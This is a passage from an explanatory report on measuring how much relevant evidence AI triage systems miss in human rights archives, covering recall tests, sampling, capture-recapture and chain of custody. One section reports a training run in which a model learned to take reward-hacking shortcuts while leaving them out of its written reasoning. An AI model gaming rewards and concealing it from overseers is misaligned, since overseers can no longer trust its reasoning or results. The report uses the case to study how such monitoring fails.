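Prevalence falls from about 1% in the top row to about 0.1% in the bottom row. The rarer the relevant material, the more a fixed elusion rate lowers recall. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point about formal guarantees. If 1% of a collection is relevant, and an audit certifies that missed items make up no more than 0.5% of the collection, the audit guarantees only 50% recall.

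An investigator who publishes an elusion rate should also publish the size of the discard pile and the number of relevant items found, so that readers can estimate what share of the relevant items the system missed.

### Blind re-review and the Broiler Chicken protocol

The elusion test has a second weakness, which a larger sample does not fix. It assumes that the reviewers judged every flagged item correctly. In the example, they rejected 8,000 flagged videos, and the calculation treats all 8,000 as irrelevant.

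The standard remedy comes from *In re Broiler Chicken*, an American antitrust case. In 2018 Grossman, the court-appointed special master, ordered the parties to check their reviewers as well as their software. According to *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, the order called for a sample of 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked not relevant, and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed. Grossman and Cormack later published a model version with samples of 400, 400 and 1,600, plus another 1,600 if the lawyers had used keywords to remove documents beforehand.

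The lawyers shuffle the samples together and give them to an expert on the case. The expert doesn't know which group a document came from, how anyone coded it before, or what score the software gave it. This matters because reviewers who know that they are looking at discards expect to find nothing. The lawyers then scale up the expert's decisions to the size of each group. Applied to the videos, with invented results for the two flagged groups, the calculation looks like this:

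| Group | Videos | Sample | Relevant on blind re-review | Estimated relevant videos |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged and confirmed | 2,000 | 400 | 360 | 1,800 |
| Flagged but rejected | 8,000 | 400 | 40 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 990 |

Recall ≈ correctly confirmed ÷ (correctly confirmed + wrongly rejected + wrongly left unflagged) = 1,800 ÷ 3,590 = 50%

The elusion test put recall at 67% for the same search. In a hypothetical example with worse reviewers, an ACEDS article shows the estimate falling from 76% to 37%. The arithmetic is sound, though the article's author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs, who benefit when courts demand stricter tests.

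The separate estimates also help investigators decide what to do next. Re-watching the 8,000 rejected videos would take one person about 133 hours and might recover 800 relevant ones. The 990 relevant videos in the discard pile are much harder to recover, because somebody would have to improve the detector or lower the threshold.

Under the model protocol, the lawyers give their opponents the expert's decisions and copies of the relevant documents that the review missed, except any that are legally privileged. Both sides then discuss whether the review is complete. Grossman and Cormack regard an estimated recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but they don't treat it as a pass mark. They also want to know what the missed documents contain. Missing a video that duplicates one already in the case file does an investigation very little harm, but if a missed video shows an attack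 that nobody knew about, the search needs more work whatever its recall.

### The 2024 comparison

In 2024, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues applied both kinds of test to the same reviews in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, which made it clearer how much the choice of test matters in practice. The documents came from an Irish lawsuit over the collapse of an insurance company, with claims of about a billion dollars. From a collection of more than 300 million documents, the study used 169,000 that belonged to three key people.

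Ten barristers looked for documents on ten topics with two software tools, Grossman and Cormack's own and one from a leading commercial provider. Both tools show reviewers documents that seem promising, learn from each decision, and rank the remaining documents again. The barristers were to stop when fewer than 5% of documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200.

The researchers then estimated the commercial tool's recall in three ways. The original reviewers did an elusion test, an independent reviewer judged the same elusion sample again, and an independent reviewer did a blind stratified test of the Broiler Chicken type. The lawsuit settled before they could finish every topic, but six have results for all three:

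| Topic | Elusion test, original reviewers | Same sample, independent reviewer | Blind stratified test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

In five of the six topics, the original elusion test gave a higher figure than the blind test, by between 16 and 36 percentage points. In topic 4, the blind test gave the higher figure. Topic 9 may be the most worrying, because two people looked at the same sample and arrived at recalls of 91% and 40%. When a sample contains only a handful of relevant documents, a few disagreements can change the result greatly.

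O'Halloran and colleagues conclude that lawyers should stop using elusion tests. That seems right for elusion tests used on their own, but the study covers only one lawsuit and gives no confidence intervals for the figures in the table. Part of the gap must also reflect disagreement about what counts as relevant, since the blind test compares the first reviewers' judgments with someone else's.

Disagreement can't explain everything, however. Under the same blind test, Grossman and Cormack's tool had recall of 81%, 87% and 93% on topics 1, 3 and 9. Both researchers co-wrote the study, so they had an interest in that result. But the barristers used Grossman and Cormack's tool first on five of the six topics in the table, so any memory of the documents should have helped the commercial tool.

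### Reviewer error

Every method so far depends on a person to decide which sampled items are relevant, and people are not very consistent. Researchers measure agreement by *overlap*, which is the number of documents that both reviewers call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which the overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. If two reviewers each mark 100 documents as relevant, an overlap of 0.35 means that they agree on only about 52 of them. When a senior archivist judged the same documents twice, the overlap between his earlier and later decisions ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

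In the Redgrave study, for example, the machine learning tool's own elusion sample put recall at 100%, while the expert's blind sample put it at 64%, according to Redgrave's report as quoted by ACEDS. The elusion sample correctly showed that the discarded documents contained almost nothing relevant. By Cormack and Grossman's figures, the software had sent the contract lawyers about 71 of the 73 documents the expert considered relevant, so a better algorithm could have added only about two. The lawyers had then rejected about 24 of the 71.

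When relevant items are rare, even a very careful reviewer can ruin an elusion test. Suppose the person who watches the 3,000 discarded videos marks one irrelevant video in every thousand as relevant. That produces about three false finds, which is the entire count in the example. Investigators can address this with little extra work by having several people check each find.

Overlooking a relevant video is harder to catch than wrongly marking one as relevant, because nobody re-watches the videos the reviewer passed over. If the reviewer overlooks a third of the relevant videos and reports three, the sample probably contained four or five. The estimate of videos the system missed then rises from 990 to about 1,500, and estimated recall falls from 67% to 57%. To correct for this, investigators need to measure how often the reviewer overlooks relevant videos by having a second person check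 part of the sample without seeing the first reviewer's decisions.

Some of the disagreement comes from vague instructions. Two munitions experts will usually agree on whether a video shows an RBK-250 bomb. Investigators who instead ask whether a video is relevant to attacks on civilians should expect a level of agreement closer to that among lawyers, who argue about similar questions.

Reviewers make mistakes, so a recall of 65% is hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with. Grossman and Cormack propose having two equally qualified teams judge the validation sample and scoring the second team against the first. If the second team finds 68% of what the first calls relevant, a machine-assisted search that finds 65% has done almost as well as people reading everything. When they proposed this method, they knew of nobody who had used it. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024),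 in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, develop the idea with two methods that build blind judgments into the review itself, so that lawyers can compare its recall with what a full manual review would have achieved.

### Validating review by language models

A large language model can classify documents from written instructions, without first learning from thousands of human decisions. The Redgrave study compared one such product, Relativity's aiR, with the same company's older machine learning tool. aiR had 88% recall and 29% precision, compared with 64% recall and 39% precision for the older tool.

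Cormack and Grossman object that these figures describe different tasks. The older tool's figure counts only documents that the contract lawyers also approved, while nobody filtered the language model's choices. When human reviewers make the final decision for both tools, recall is 64% for the older tool and 60% for the language model. Without human reviewers, recall is 97% for the older tool and 88% for the language model. However, using the older tool without reviewers would have meant accepting far more irrelevant documents.

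They conclude that the language model is comparable to the older tool, not better. They also report that their own method matched it after learning from only 2,000 human decisions. They have a patent on that method, which gives them an interest in the outcome. The data come from one case and one set of instructions, which Redgrave keeps confidential. The opioid litigation also received heavy press coverage, and a language model might do worse on events that few people have written about.

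Older tools give each document a score, so investigators can raise recall by gradually lowering the threshold. The language model instead sorted documents into a few categories, which left only two practical cut-off points. To reach 88% recall, Redgrave had to include the documents that the model labelled "marginal" and those it had failed to process properly.

Ahmadia and colleagues set out a procedure for validating this kind of review. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, but their advice would make its product easier to challenge:

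1. **Develop.** Experts write the instructions, try them on a small and varied set of documents, and revise them until the model's decisions look right.
2. **Validate.** Before the full run, they test the instructions on a fresh random sample. Whoever wrote the instructions should not have judged or seen that sample.
3. **Apply.** If the results are good enough, the model classifies the whole collection.
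4. **Validate again.** At the end, reviewers judge a random sample of everything, because the collection may have grown and people may have overridden some of the model's decisions.

A validation result applies only to the model, instructions and collection that were tested. If the vendor updates the model, the investigators may have to repeat the test. Ahmadia and colleagues also warn against relying on the explanations that a language model writes for its decisions. These can help a reviewer spot a misunderstanding, but they may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and they can make people trust the model too much.

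The suggested sample of about 1,000 documents is large enough only if relevant ones are reasonably common. In the video archive, 1,000 random videos would contain about three relevant ones, too few to distinguish a good set of instructions from a poor one.

They also recommend that, after the blind judgments, reviewers revisit every case where they disagreed with the model and change their judgments if they wish. This catches honest slips, but it also lets reviewers defer to the model. Ahmadia and colleagues want a log of every change. An investigator could go further and publish recall before and after the changes.

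### Deciding when to stop

Reviewers using software that learns continuously must decide when to stop looking. They commonly estimate recall after every batch and stop as soon as the estimate reaches the target. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that this approach is biased, because the estimate fluctuates by chance and a team that keeps checking tends to stop when it happens to be too high. In their simple example with a target of 50%, a team that measures its progress with ten sampled documents stops, on average, at a true recall of about 45%.

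Repeating an elusion test until it passes causes the same problem. Suppose the true elusion rate is 0.1%, and a team will stop when a sample of 1,000 discards contains nothing relevant. The team has a 37% chance of passing on any one attempt. If it tries up to five times, and reviews too little between attempts to change the elusion rate, its chance of passing at least once is about 90%.

Lewis and colleagues solve this by fixing the stopping rule in advance. Before the review begins, someone draws a random sample from the collection and identifies the relevant items in it. The reviewers then work as normal, without knowing which items are in the sample, and stop when they have found a set number of its relevant items.

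For a recall target of 80%, one option is to sample until there are 14 relevant items and stop only after the reviewers have found all 14. If they had found less than 80% of the relevant material, the chance that it would include all 14 is less than 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4%. The general rule, for *r* relevant items in the sample, a recall target *t* and 95% confidence, is to stop at the smallest number *j* for which

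Σ (from *k* = 0 to *j* − 1) C(*r*, *k*) × *t*ᵏ × (1 − *t*)ʳ⁻ᵏ ≥ 0.95

where C(*r*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *r*. The sum is the probability that fewer than *j* of the sampled items fall within the first *t* of the relevant material. Lewis and colleagues call this the Quantile Binomial Confidence Bound rule. It guarantees that, in at least 95% of random samples, recall will have reached the target when the reviewers stop.

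The guarantee holds for any ranking method, though a bad one would make the reviewers work for longer. It requires that the sample is random and its labels are correct. If someone wrongly labels one of the 14 items as relevant, and the reviewers rightly reject it, they will never reach 14 and will have to go through the whole collection.

Larger samples allow for some failures and let the reviewers stop sooner:

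| Relevant items in the sample | Number to find before stopping | Share found | Random videos needed, at 3 relevant per 1,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | about 4,700 |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | about 10,000 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | about 53,000 |

All three options guarantee the same 80%. With the smallest sample, reviewers may have to continue far beyond the target to find the last sampled item. Lewis and colleagues simulated reviews of news articles on nine topics. For one topic, the worst of 100 reviews took 14 times as much work with 14 sampled items as with 30. For most of the nine topics, a larger sample reduced the work required in the worst case. In an archive where relevant videos are very rare, though, collecting the sample may itself take more work than investigators can manage.

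### Seeded test items

Investigators can avoid the search for rare relevant items by supplying their own. A seeded test item is an item that they already know to be relevant and place in the collection to see whether the process finds it. If they add *s* of them and the process finds *k*, then

Recall ≈ *k* ÷ *s*

Suppose investigators hide 50 relevant videos among the million and the process finds 45. The estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 97%. To get 50 relevant videos by random sampling, they would have to watch about 17,000. Seeded videos can test human reviewers as well as software, because investigators can count the ones a reviewer wrongly rejects.

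Seeding works only if the seeds are as hard to find as the rest of the relevant material. Lewis and colleagues meet this condition by drawing their test items at random. Investigators, however, can seed only videos that somebody has already found, and those are likely to be the easy ones. Suppose all 50 seeds are clear daytime footage, and the system finds 90% of them. If half of the real relevant videos are dark or blurred, and the system finds only 50% of those, its true recall is 70%.

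Investigators can make this assumption more plausible by taking seeds from sources independent of the triage system, such as videos that witnesses handed over or that a researcher found by hand. Videos that the system was trained on or found in an earlier run are useless as seeds because it will probably find them again. Footage of a plastic replica in a wet forest has some value as a seed, but finding it is only weak evidence that the system would find a video that a frightened person filmed from a window.

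The seeds should also look like everything else in the collection. If a messaging app compressed all the real videos but not the seeds, the test will be too easy, and reviewers may learn to recognise the seeds. Someone outside the review team has to keep a list of the seeds and remove them before anyone counts the results.

### Two searches of the same collection

The last method uses two searches and needs no sample. Ecologists developed it to count animals: they catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For an archive, one search replaces each catch. If search A finds *a* relevant items, search B finds *b*, and *m* items appear in both, then

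Total relevant items ≈ *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

Suppose A is the triage system from the running example, which found 2,000 relevant videos, and B is a keyword search of captions and transcribed speech, which found 1,500. If 1,000 videos appear in both results, the estimated total is 2,000 × 1,500 ÷ 1,000 = 3,000. The same estimate follows from using B's results to test A. The system found 1,000 of B's 1,500 videos, so its recall is about 67%. The two searches together found 2,500 videos, which leaves about 500 that both missed.

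This capture-recapture method assumes that the searches are independent, so that A is no more likely to find a video that B found than one that B missed. Real searches often break this assumption, because the features that make a video easy for one system to find usually make it easy for another. For example, suppose there are 3,000 relevant videos, half of them easy to find and half hard, and two systems each find 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each system finds 1,800 videos, and about 1,350 appear in both results. The formula then estimates a total of 2,400 videos instead of 3,000, and puts each system's recall at 75% instead of 60%.

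Two image detectors trained on the same photographs are a poor choice for the two searches, since they may agree mainly because of their shared training. An image detector and a search of written captions have less in common, though both may do badly on a short clip posted without a description. If investigators instead design the second search specifically to find what the first one missed, the overlap will be too small and the estimated total too high. Under either design, they must remove irrelevant items from both sets of results and match duplicates correctly, because an unrecognised copy makes the overlap look smaller.

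Where the searches are likely to share weaknesses, the result is best read as a minimum, meaning that both missed at least about 500 videos. Investigators can test it with a method that Grossman and Cormack recommend for comparing two reviews. They divide the collection into items that both reviews found, items that only one found, and items that neither found, and give an expert a blind random sample from each group. Capture-recapture relies on an assumption to estimate how many relevant videos are in the last group, whereas the expert checks a sample of it. If the expert found five relevant videos in a sample of 3,000 from that group, the estimate of joint misses would be about 1,600, and the investigators would have good reason to suspect that their two searches tended to miss the same kinds of videos.

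## When misses are not random

An estimated recall of 80% means that the system missed about a fifth of the relevant material, but it doesn't show what kind of material was missed. If the misses were spread evenly, comparisons between places, months or armies would still be roughly right. But the missing fifth may be mostly night footage, or posts in a language the system handles badly.

Statisticians call this problem *selection bias*, meaning that some events are more likely than others to enter the data. *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict* (Price and Ball, 2014) gives a simple case. If observers report nearly every killing in the cities and few in the countryside, the record will show a mainly urban conflict, regardless of where most people are dying. Price and Ball work at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that produces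 statistics for truth commissions and tribunals. Most of HRDAG's evidence on this problem comes from lists of the dead, not from AI triage, but a biased search distorts a count in the same way as a biased list.

### Material that never reached the collection

A random sample of the collection can't reveal a coverage gap, because every item in the sample is already in the collection. Investigators have to look for gaps using sources outside it.

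The Syrian Archive could measure how much of its material had disappeared from platforms because it had saved its own copies. Deutch (2020), in *Challenges in Codifying Events Within Large and Diverse Data Sets*, reports that by May 2020, 343,339 of the archive's YouTube videos, or 19.89%, were no longer publicly available, up from 13.04% in April 2019. The share of its saved tweets that had disappeared rose from 6.78% to 12.51%. Deutch attributes the loss of thousands of YouTube channels to the automated flagging that platforms introduced from 2017, when governments were pressing them to remove extremist content.

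These figures cover only material that the Archive saved, and nobody knows how much disappeared before the Archive could save it. YouTube removed 31.9 million videos of all kinds in 2019, more than a third of them before anyone had watched them.

Recall does not count material that was deleted before it could be collected. Suppose people post 1,000 videos of attacks on civilians, and the platform deletes the 600 most graphic before investigators can save them. A triage system that finds 380 of the remaining 400 has 95% recall, but the investigators have only 38% of the original videos.

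Some events never produce a post, because the area has no internet or the witnesses are afraid. According to HRDAG's *Core Concepts*, the most frequent source of bias is that some victims and witnesses trust the organisation collecting the data and others don't.

The size of an event also affects whether it is recorded. Price and Ball cite a comparison of two databases of violence in Iraq, one from the US military and one from Iraq Body Count, which draws on the media and other sources. About 94% of events that killed 20 or more people appeared to be in both, compared with 17% of single killings, so at least one database was missing many of the single killings. A faction that uses car bombs will look worse in such data than one that shoots people individually, even if both kill the same number. Price and Ball found a similar pattern within Iraq Body Count's records, but HRDAG's *Update of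 Iraq and Syria Data in New Paper* (2015) says that they later corrected that analysis, so the comparison of the two databases is the safer evidence.

Price and Ball also compared four lists of people killed in Tartus, a province of Syria. All four show a peak in May 2013, the month of an alleged massacre in Banias. Three show very little violence before or after it, which makes the massacre look like an isolated event. The fourth, from the Violations Documentation Centre, shows reported killings rising month after month for a year beforehand. Investigators with only the first three lists would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Price and Ball do not call the fourth list correct, since nobody can tell from the lists alone what it missed. Deutch says the Centre was also among the groups that later lost YouTube channels.

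Coverage can change from one day to the next. A journalist once asked HRDAG for its data on documented deaths in Syria, to make a graphic of deaths over time. HRDAG's *Why raw data doesn’t support analysis of violence* reproduces the refusal, which included this invented example:

| Day | Killings | Share recorded | Killings recorded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Thursday | 150 | 67% | 100 |
| Friday | 150 | 80% | 120 |
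| Saturday | 160 | 50% | 80 |

Saturday was the worst day, but it looks like the quietest because some of the people recording deaths stayed at home with their families.

### Unequal recall inside the collection

As the earlier example of two warring parties showed, a triage system that finds one side's abuses more easily makes that side look worse. Investigators might hope to correct the counts with an overall recall figure. Suppose sides A and B each commit 1,000 abuses, each abuse leaves one video, and the system learned mostly from A's vehicles and from speech in A's language:

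| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abuses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 50% |
| Abuses found | 900 | 500 |
| Estimate using overall recall (70%) | 1,286 | 714 |
| Estimate using each side's own recall | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Dividing both counts by the overall 70% raises them by the same proportion, so A still appears to have committed 80% more abuses than B. The bias can also reverse the true order. If B had committed 1,500 abuses, the investigators would have found 750 of them and still named A as the worse offender.

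A recent search of California police records shows how difficult it is to rule out non-random misses. *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely* (Andrews, 2026) describes a classifier that searches about 2.8 million pages for the first page of any notice telling an officer that they are under investigation. Layouts differ by county, so the developers limited how many training pages could come from any one county. Otherwise, the classifier might have learned the templates of a few heavily documented departments.

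The tool found 92.7% of the notices in a test on 462 pages that people had checked. That is a good result, but the published percentages imply that the test contained only about 109 notices, an average of fewer than two for each of California's 58 counties. A researcher comparing how often two sheriffs investigate deputies couldn't use the overall recall to rule out the possibility that the tool misses more notices from one of them because their templates differ.

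Errors in the training labels can also be uneven. The developers used a large language model to check many of the labels, and it agreed with human reviewers about 91.5% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in borderline documents, such as interview notifications and orders to surrender equipment, which the model too often labelled as notices. A more complex version of the classifier did better in tests that included the model's labels, but its advantage disappeared on the pages that people had checked. Andrews concludes that it had learned the labelling model's quirks. Investigators who test a classifier only against labels from the same model used to label its training data can easily mistake shared errors for accuracy.

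Recorded speech is another likely source of unequal recall. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people working in US public defence, who saw the most promise for AI in reviewing large volumes of digital evidence. The paper warns that bias against African American English could distort transcripts of jail calls. If the software garbles a remark that helps the defendant, a keyword search of the transcript won't find it. The warning is based on research into the criminal sentences that language models recommended, not into transcription, so it is a good reason to measure recall by dialect but doesn't show how large the difference would be.

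### When new material no longer resembles the old

A system's recall can fall even though nobody has changed the system, because new material gradually becomes less like the examples it was trained on. This is called *drift*. For example, armies adopt new weapons, people buy better phones, and agencies redesign their forms.

Suppose an archive receives 1,000 relevant videos every month. In January they all show familiar aircraft, and the system finds 90% of them. By December, 600 of the 1,000 show a new type of drone, and the system finds only 40% of those. The monthly count falls from 900 to 600, so a chart of it would seem to show that attacks fell by a third. Citing a recall estimate from January would make the chart look more trustworthy than it is, because the estimate would be accurate for January but not for December.

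The archive searches described earlier did not directly measure drift, though the sharper footage from Ukraine is one reason to expect it. Comparisons over time can be unreliable even when no AI is used. Gohdes and Price (2013) reanalysed the data behind the PRIO Battle Deaths Dataset, the most comprehensive collection of its kind at the time, and could not clearly determine from it whether battle deaths had risen or fallen since the Second World War.

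Drift is hardest to notice when nobody reviews low-scoring items. In the police records, 91.4% of pages score below 0.1. Andrews suggests that a pipeline could reject these automatically, because every test page that scored this low was correctly rejected. But the test contained only about 350 pages that were not notices. Even if all of them had scored below 0.1 and had come from a random sample of such pages, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 22,000 missed notices among the 2.6 million low-scoring pages. The real number is probably much lower, since notices are rare. The bigger danger is that a department later rewrites its standard letter and the new notices score below 0.1, so nobody reads them.

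### When the people or systems under scrutiny change

Sometimes the material changes because its subjects know they are being watched. A unit can cover its insignia if it learns that investigators search for them. The party under investigation may also be able to keep evidence out of the collection.

This nearly happened to South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Patrick Ball, who worked on the Commission's data, recalls in *Who Is Missing From the Data?* that leaders of the Inkatha Freedom Party, which had fought a deadly conflict with the African National Congress, discouraged their supporters from giving statements. Senior commissioners eventually warned the party that people who gave no statement would not be eligible for compensation. Its members then gave more than 8,000 statements in the last weeks of the work, over a third of the final total. If the Commission had stopped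 collecting statements slightly earlier, its database would have lacked most of one side's account of the conflict.

An AI model's behaviour can adapt in a similar way without any intention to hide. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators can search that text for signs of misconduct. A model can also get a high score in training without doing the task properly, which is called a *reward hack*. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning too.

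Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

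A search that looks only for admissions in the reasoning can't find the silent shortcuts, so its highest possible recall fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. Suppose a batch of transcripts contained 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the number grew by the same 26%. Even a perfect search for admissions would have found 888 at the start and about 801 at the end. Its users would have reported about 10% fewer shortcuts, while silent shortcuts rose from 112 to about 459.

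In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google analysed one small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to other models. But investigators who rely on a model's written reasoning need to know whether anything in training rewarded the model for leaving things out of that reasoning.

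Google could detect the change because it also examined the solutions. Shortcuts that left no sign in either the solutions or the reasoning would be missing from both percentages.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy for unequal recall is to measure it separately for each group that a finding compares. If investigators want to compare sides A and B, they need a random sample of relevant videos from each. This takes a lot of reviewing. With 20 relevant videos per group, a system that finds 18 has an estimated recall of 90% and a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. One that finds 15 has an estimate of 75% and an interval of 51% to 91%. A sample of this size would probably reveal a difference between 90% and 50%, but not one between 90% and 75%. If 3 videos in every 1,000 are relevant, finding 20 means watching about 6,700 for each group. Investigators therefore have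 to decide early which comparisons they most want to make, and they will not detect differences in recall between groups they did not test.

Subgroup recall also can't correct for unequal coverage. Suppose A and B each committed 1,000 abuses, but 80% of A's reached the collection and only 40% of B's did. A perfect correction for recall would produce totals of 800 and 400, and the investigators would still conclude that A committed twice as many abuses as B.

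To find coverage gaps, investigators need sources that collect information in different ways, such as hospital records, interviews and satellite images. Price and Ball warn that adding sources with similar interests can amplify a bias. They add that some of the most severely biased datasets they had studied came from automated collection.

Investigators can extend the capture-recapture method from two lists of individual victims to three or more. Statisticians call this *multiple systems estimation*, and HRDAG's *Counting Conflict-Related Homicides in Colombia from 1985–2018* is one application. A third list helps with a problem raised in HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation*. Families who report a death to a human rights group may avoid the government but often tell their church. The human rights group's list will then overlap too little with the government's and too much with the church's.

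Suppose a human rights group, a hospital and a church have recorded these deaths:

| Lists on which the death appears | Deaths |
|---|---:|
| Group only | 300 |
| Hospital only | 200 |
| Church only | 100 |
| Group and hospital | 100 |
| Group and church | 60 |
| Hospital and church | 40 |
| All three | 20 |

The simplest model that allows every pair of lists to be related estimates the deaths on none of them as

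Missing deaths ≈ (all three × group only × hospital only × church only) ÷ (group and hospital × group and church × hospital and church)

= (20 × 300 × 200 × 100) ÷ (100 × 60 × 40) = 500

The lists contain 820 deaths, so the estimated total is 1,320. The model assumes that the relationship between any two lists is the same for deaths on the third list as for deaths not on it. The estimate is also very sensitive to small overlaps. If 20 deaths instead of 40 appeared on only the hospital and church lists, the estimate of missing deaths would double from 500 to 1,000. If there were none, the formula would divide by zero. This problem arises in research on human trafficking, where some lists have no names in common. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (Chan, Silverman and Vincent, 2019) develops methods for such data. No method of this kind can count people who had no chance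 of appearing on any list, such as villagers who were afraid of all three organisations.

Detecting drift requires repeated checks. Investigators can send reviewers a steady stream of items, chosen at random regardless of score and shown without their scores. If reviewers watch 200 such videos a week, and 3 in every 1,000 are relevant, they will see about 31 relevant videos in a year. A system with 90% recall should have found about 28 of those, and one whose recall has fallen to 50% only about 16. Investigators can therefore detect a large decline within a year, but hardly within a month, when reviewers will see only two or three relevant videos. They can detect a decline sooner by sampling new kinds of material more heavily, provided they record the sampling rates and adjust for them afterwards.

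The stream can also catch some adaptation, but only if reviewers look at more than the signal that has changed. A reviewer who reads only a model's reasoning will miss a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention, just as the software did, so reviewers also have to check what the model produced.

Some gaps will remain, and investigators can say which conclusions the data do not support. HRDAG's 2013 report on killings in Syria has sections on what its analyses leave out and what readers can and cannot conclude from them. *Updated Statistical Analysis of Documentation of Killings in the Syrian Arab Republic* (Price, Gohdes and Ball, 2014) presents its findings as *documented* killings. A useful statement of limits names the comparison to avoid, since a warning that the data may be incomplete applies to almost every archive. A note that the counts should not be used to compare March with April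 would have answered the journalist's request in advance.

Such a warning does not improve the numbers, and people who copy a chart may leave it out. Publishing too much detail can also help the people under investigation. If a report says that recall is 90% by day and 50% by night, a commander learns when an attack is less likely to be found. Investigators can reduce that risk by publishing which comparisons are unsafe and giving the detailed recall figures confidentially to a court or an independent reviewer.

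## Recording custody of the item and of the decision that selected it

An outsider can check a miss rate only if the investigators kept the items that the system set aside and a record of how it scored them. Investigators already keep a similar record for the evidence they use, called a chain of custody, which lists who held an item, when, and what they did to it. A machine search also needs a selection record, which documents how the software and the reviewers decided which items people would examine. Chain of custody is well established, and free tools automate much of the work, but investigators have only partial models to follow for the selection record.

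### Capturing and storing an item

An investigator who finds the villager's video of an airstrike needs to save more than the video. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley set a minimum of three things for material that may go to court: the web address, the page's source code, and an image of the full page with the date and time. They also recommend saving the media files, any metadata, relevant context such as comments, and details of the capture, including who made it and from which IP address. A comment can matter as much as the video, for instance if a neighbour wrote that the video showed last year's strike.

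The method of capture affects how much anyone can check later. In *Best Practices for Web Archiving*, a white paper from Starling Lab at Stanford, Martin and Simon (2022) rank a lone screenshot lowest because it is easy to forge. They prefer captures that include the page's code and media and ideally let a user replay the page in a browser. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives* describes the WACZ format, which packs the page's data, an index, metadata and a list of hashes into one file. Martin and Simon also warn that a page from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old websites, can combine parts saved at different times, so a court may see a page that never existed in that form.

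The investigator's software next computes a hash of the file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string. If a hash computed in court matches the one from the day of capture, the file has not changed since.

A matching hash proves only that the data hasn't changed since it was collected. Martin and Simon write that it also proves the data authentic, which is true only in the archivist's sense of unchanged. If someone staged the smoke or reposted footage from another war, the hashes will still match. WITNESS's *making your metadata matter part 2* (2020) advises people who film abuses to consider when an app generated the metadata and who could have altered it. If the villager filmed the strike on 4 May and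 the investigator saved the post on 7 May, the investigator's hash can't reveal an edit made in those three days.

A hash mismatch shows that two files differ, but not that anyone tampered with the footage. Platforms and messaging apps compress videos, so two copies that look identical often have different hashes.

Storing the hash beside the file offers little protection against an insider who can replace both. A trusted timestamp makes it much harder to do so undetected. The investigator's software sends only the hash, not the footage, to an outside timestamp authority, which adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result. This shows that a file with that hash existed by that time, but not when the villager filmed it. The investigator can also add a digital signature to show who made the capture.

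Someone might still accuse the investigator of inventing the page before hashing it. Starling Lab addresses this with *Witness Servers*, several computers run by institutions that capture the same page at the same time at an archivist's request. If their captures match, the website probably did show that page, though the page's content may still be false.

The original then goes into storage, and analysts brighten, crop or annotate only working copies. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center want a record of every change, including the making of each copy. They cite technical advice to keep at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. Because storage media decay, they also suggest regularly rechecking the hashes of randomly chosen files. The chain of custody also includes an access log of who opened the file and when.

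### How Mnemonic, eyeWitness and Bellingcat do it

Mnemonic's Syrian Archive follows most of these steps automatically. Its software takes a screenshot, downloads the web page, and keeps the old file format when it converts a video. It computes two hashes, MD5 and SHA-256, and gets a timestamp from an outside company, Enigio. The SHA-256 hash matters more because it is now easy to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

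The eyeWitness to Atrocities app, which the International Bar Association launched in 2015, computes the first hash during filming. When the user uploads the footage, the system computes a second hash and compares the two, then logs everyone who accesses the file. This would close the three-day gap in the villager's case, although a user could still film a staged scene.

However, few witnesses have such an app. The International Bar Association's *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities marks ten years of capturing evidence* (2025) reports more than 85,000 photos, videos and audio recordings, while the Syrian Archive alone lists 3,578,591 preserved videos. Most of the material a triage system searches will therefore lack a hash made at the moment of filming.

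Bellingcat's *Auto Archiver* downloads each post in a list of links and records the results in a spreadsheet. According to Auto Archiver's *WACZ Enricher (and Extractor)*, the tool can also save whole pages as WACZ files, which it leaves unchanged when it extracts videos from them. In *The Open Source Tool That Has Preserved 150,000 Pieces of Online Evidence*, Roberston and Clark (2025) report that it has preserved 150,000 items.

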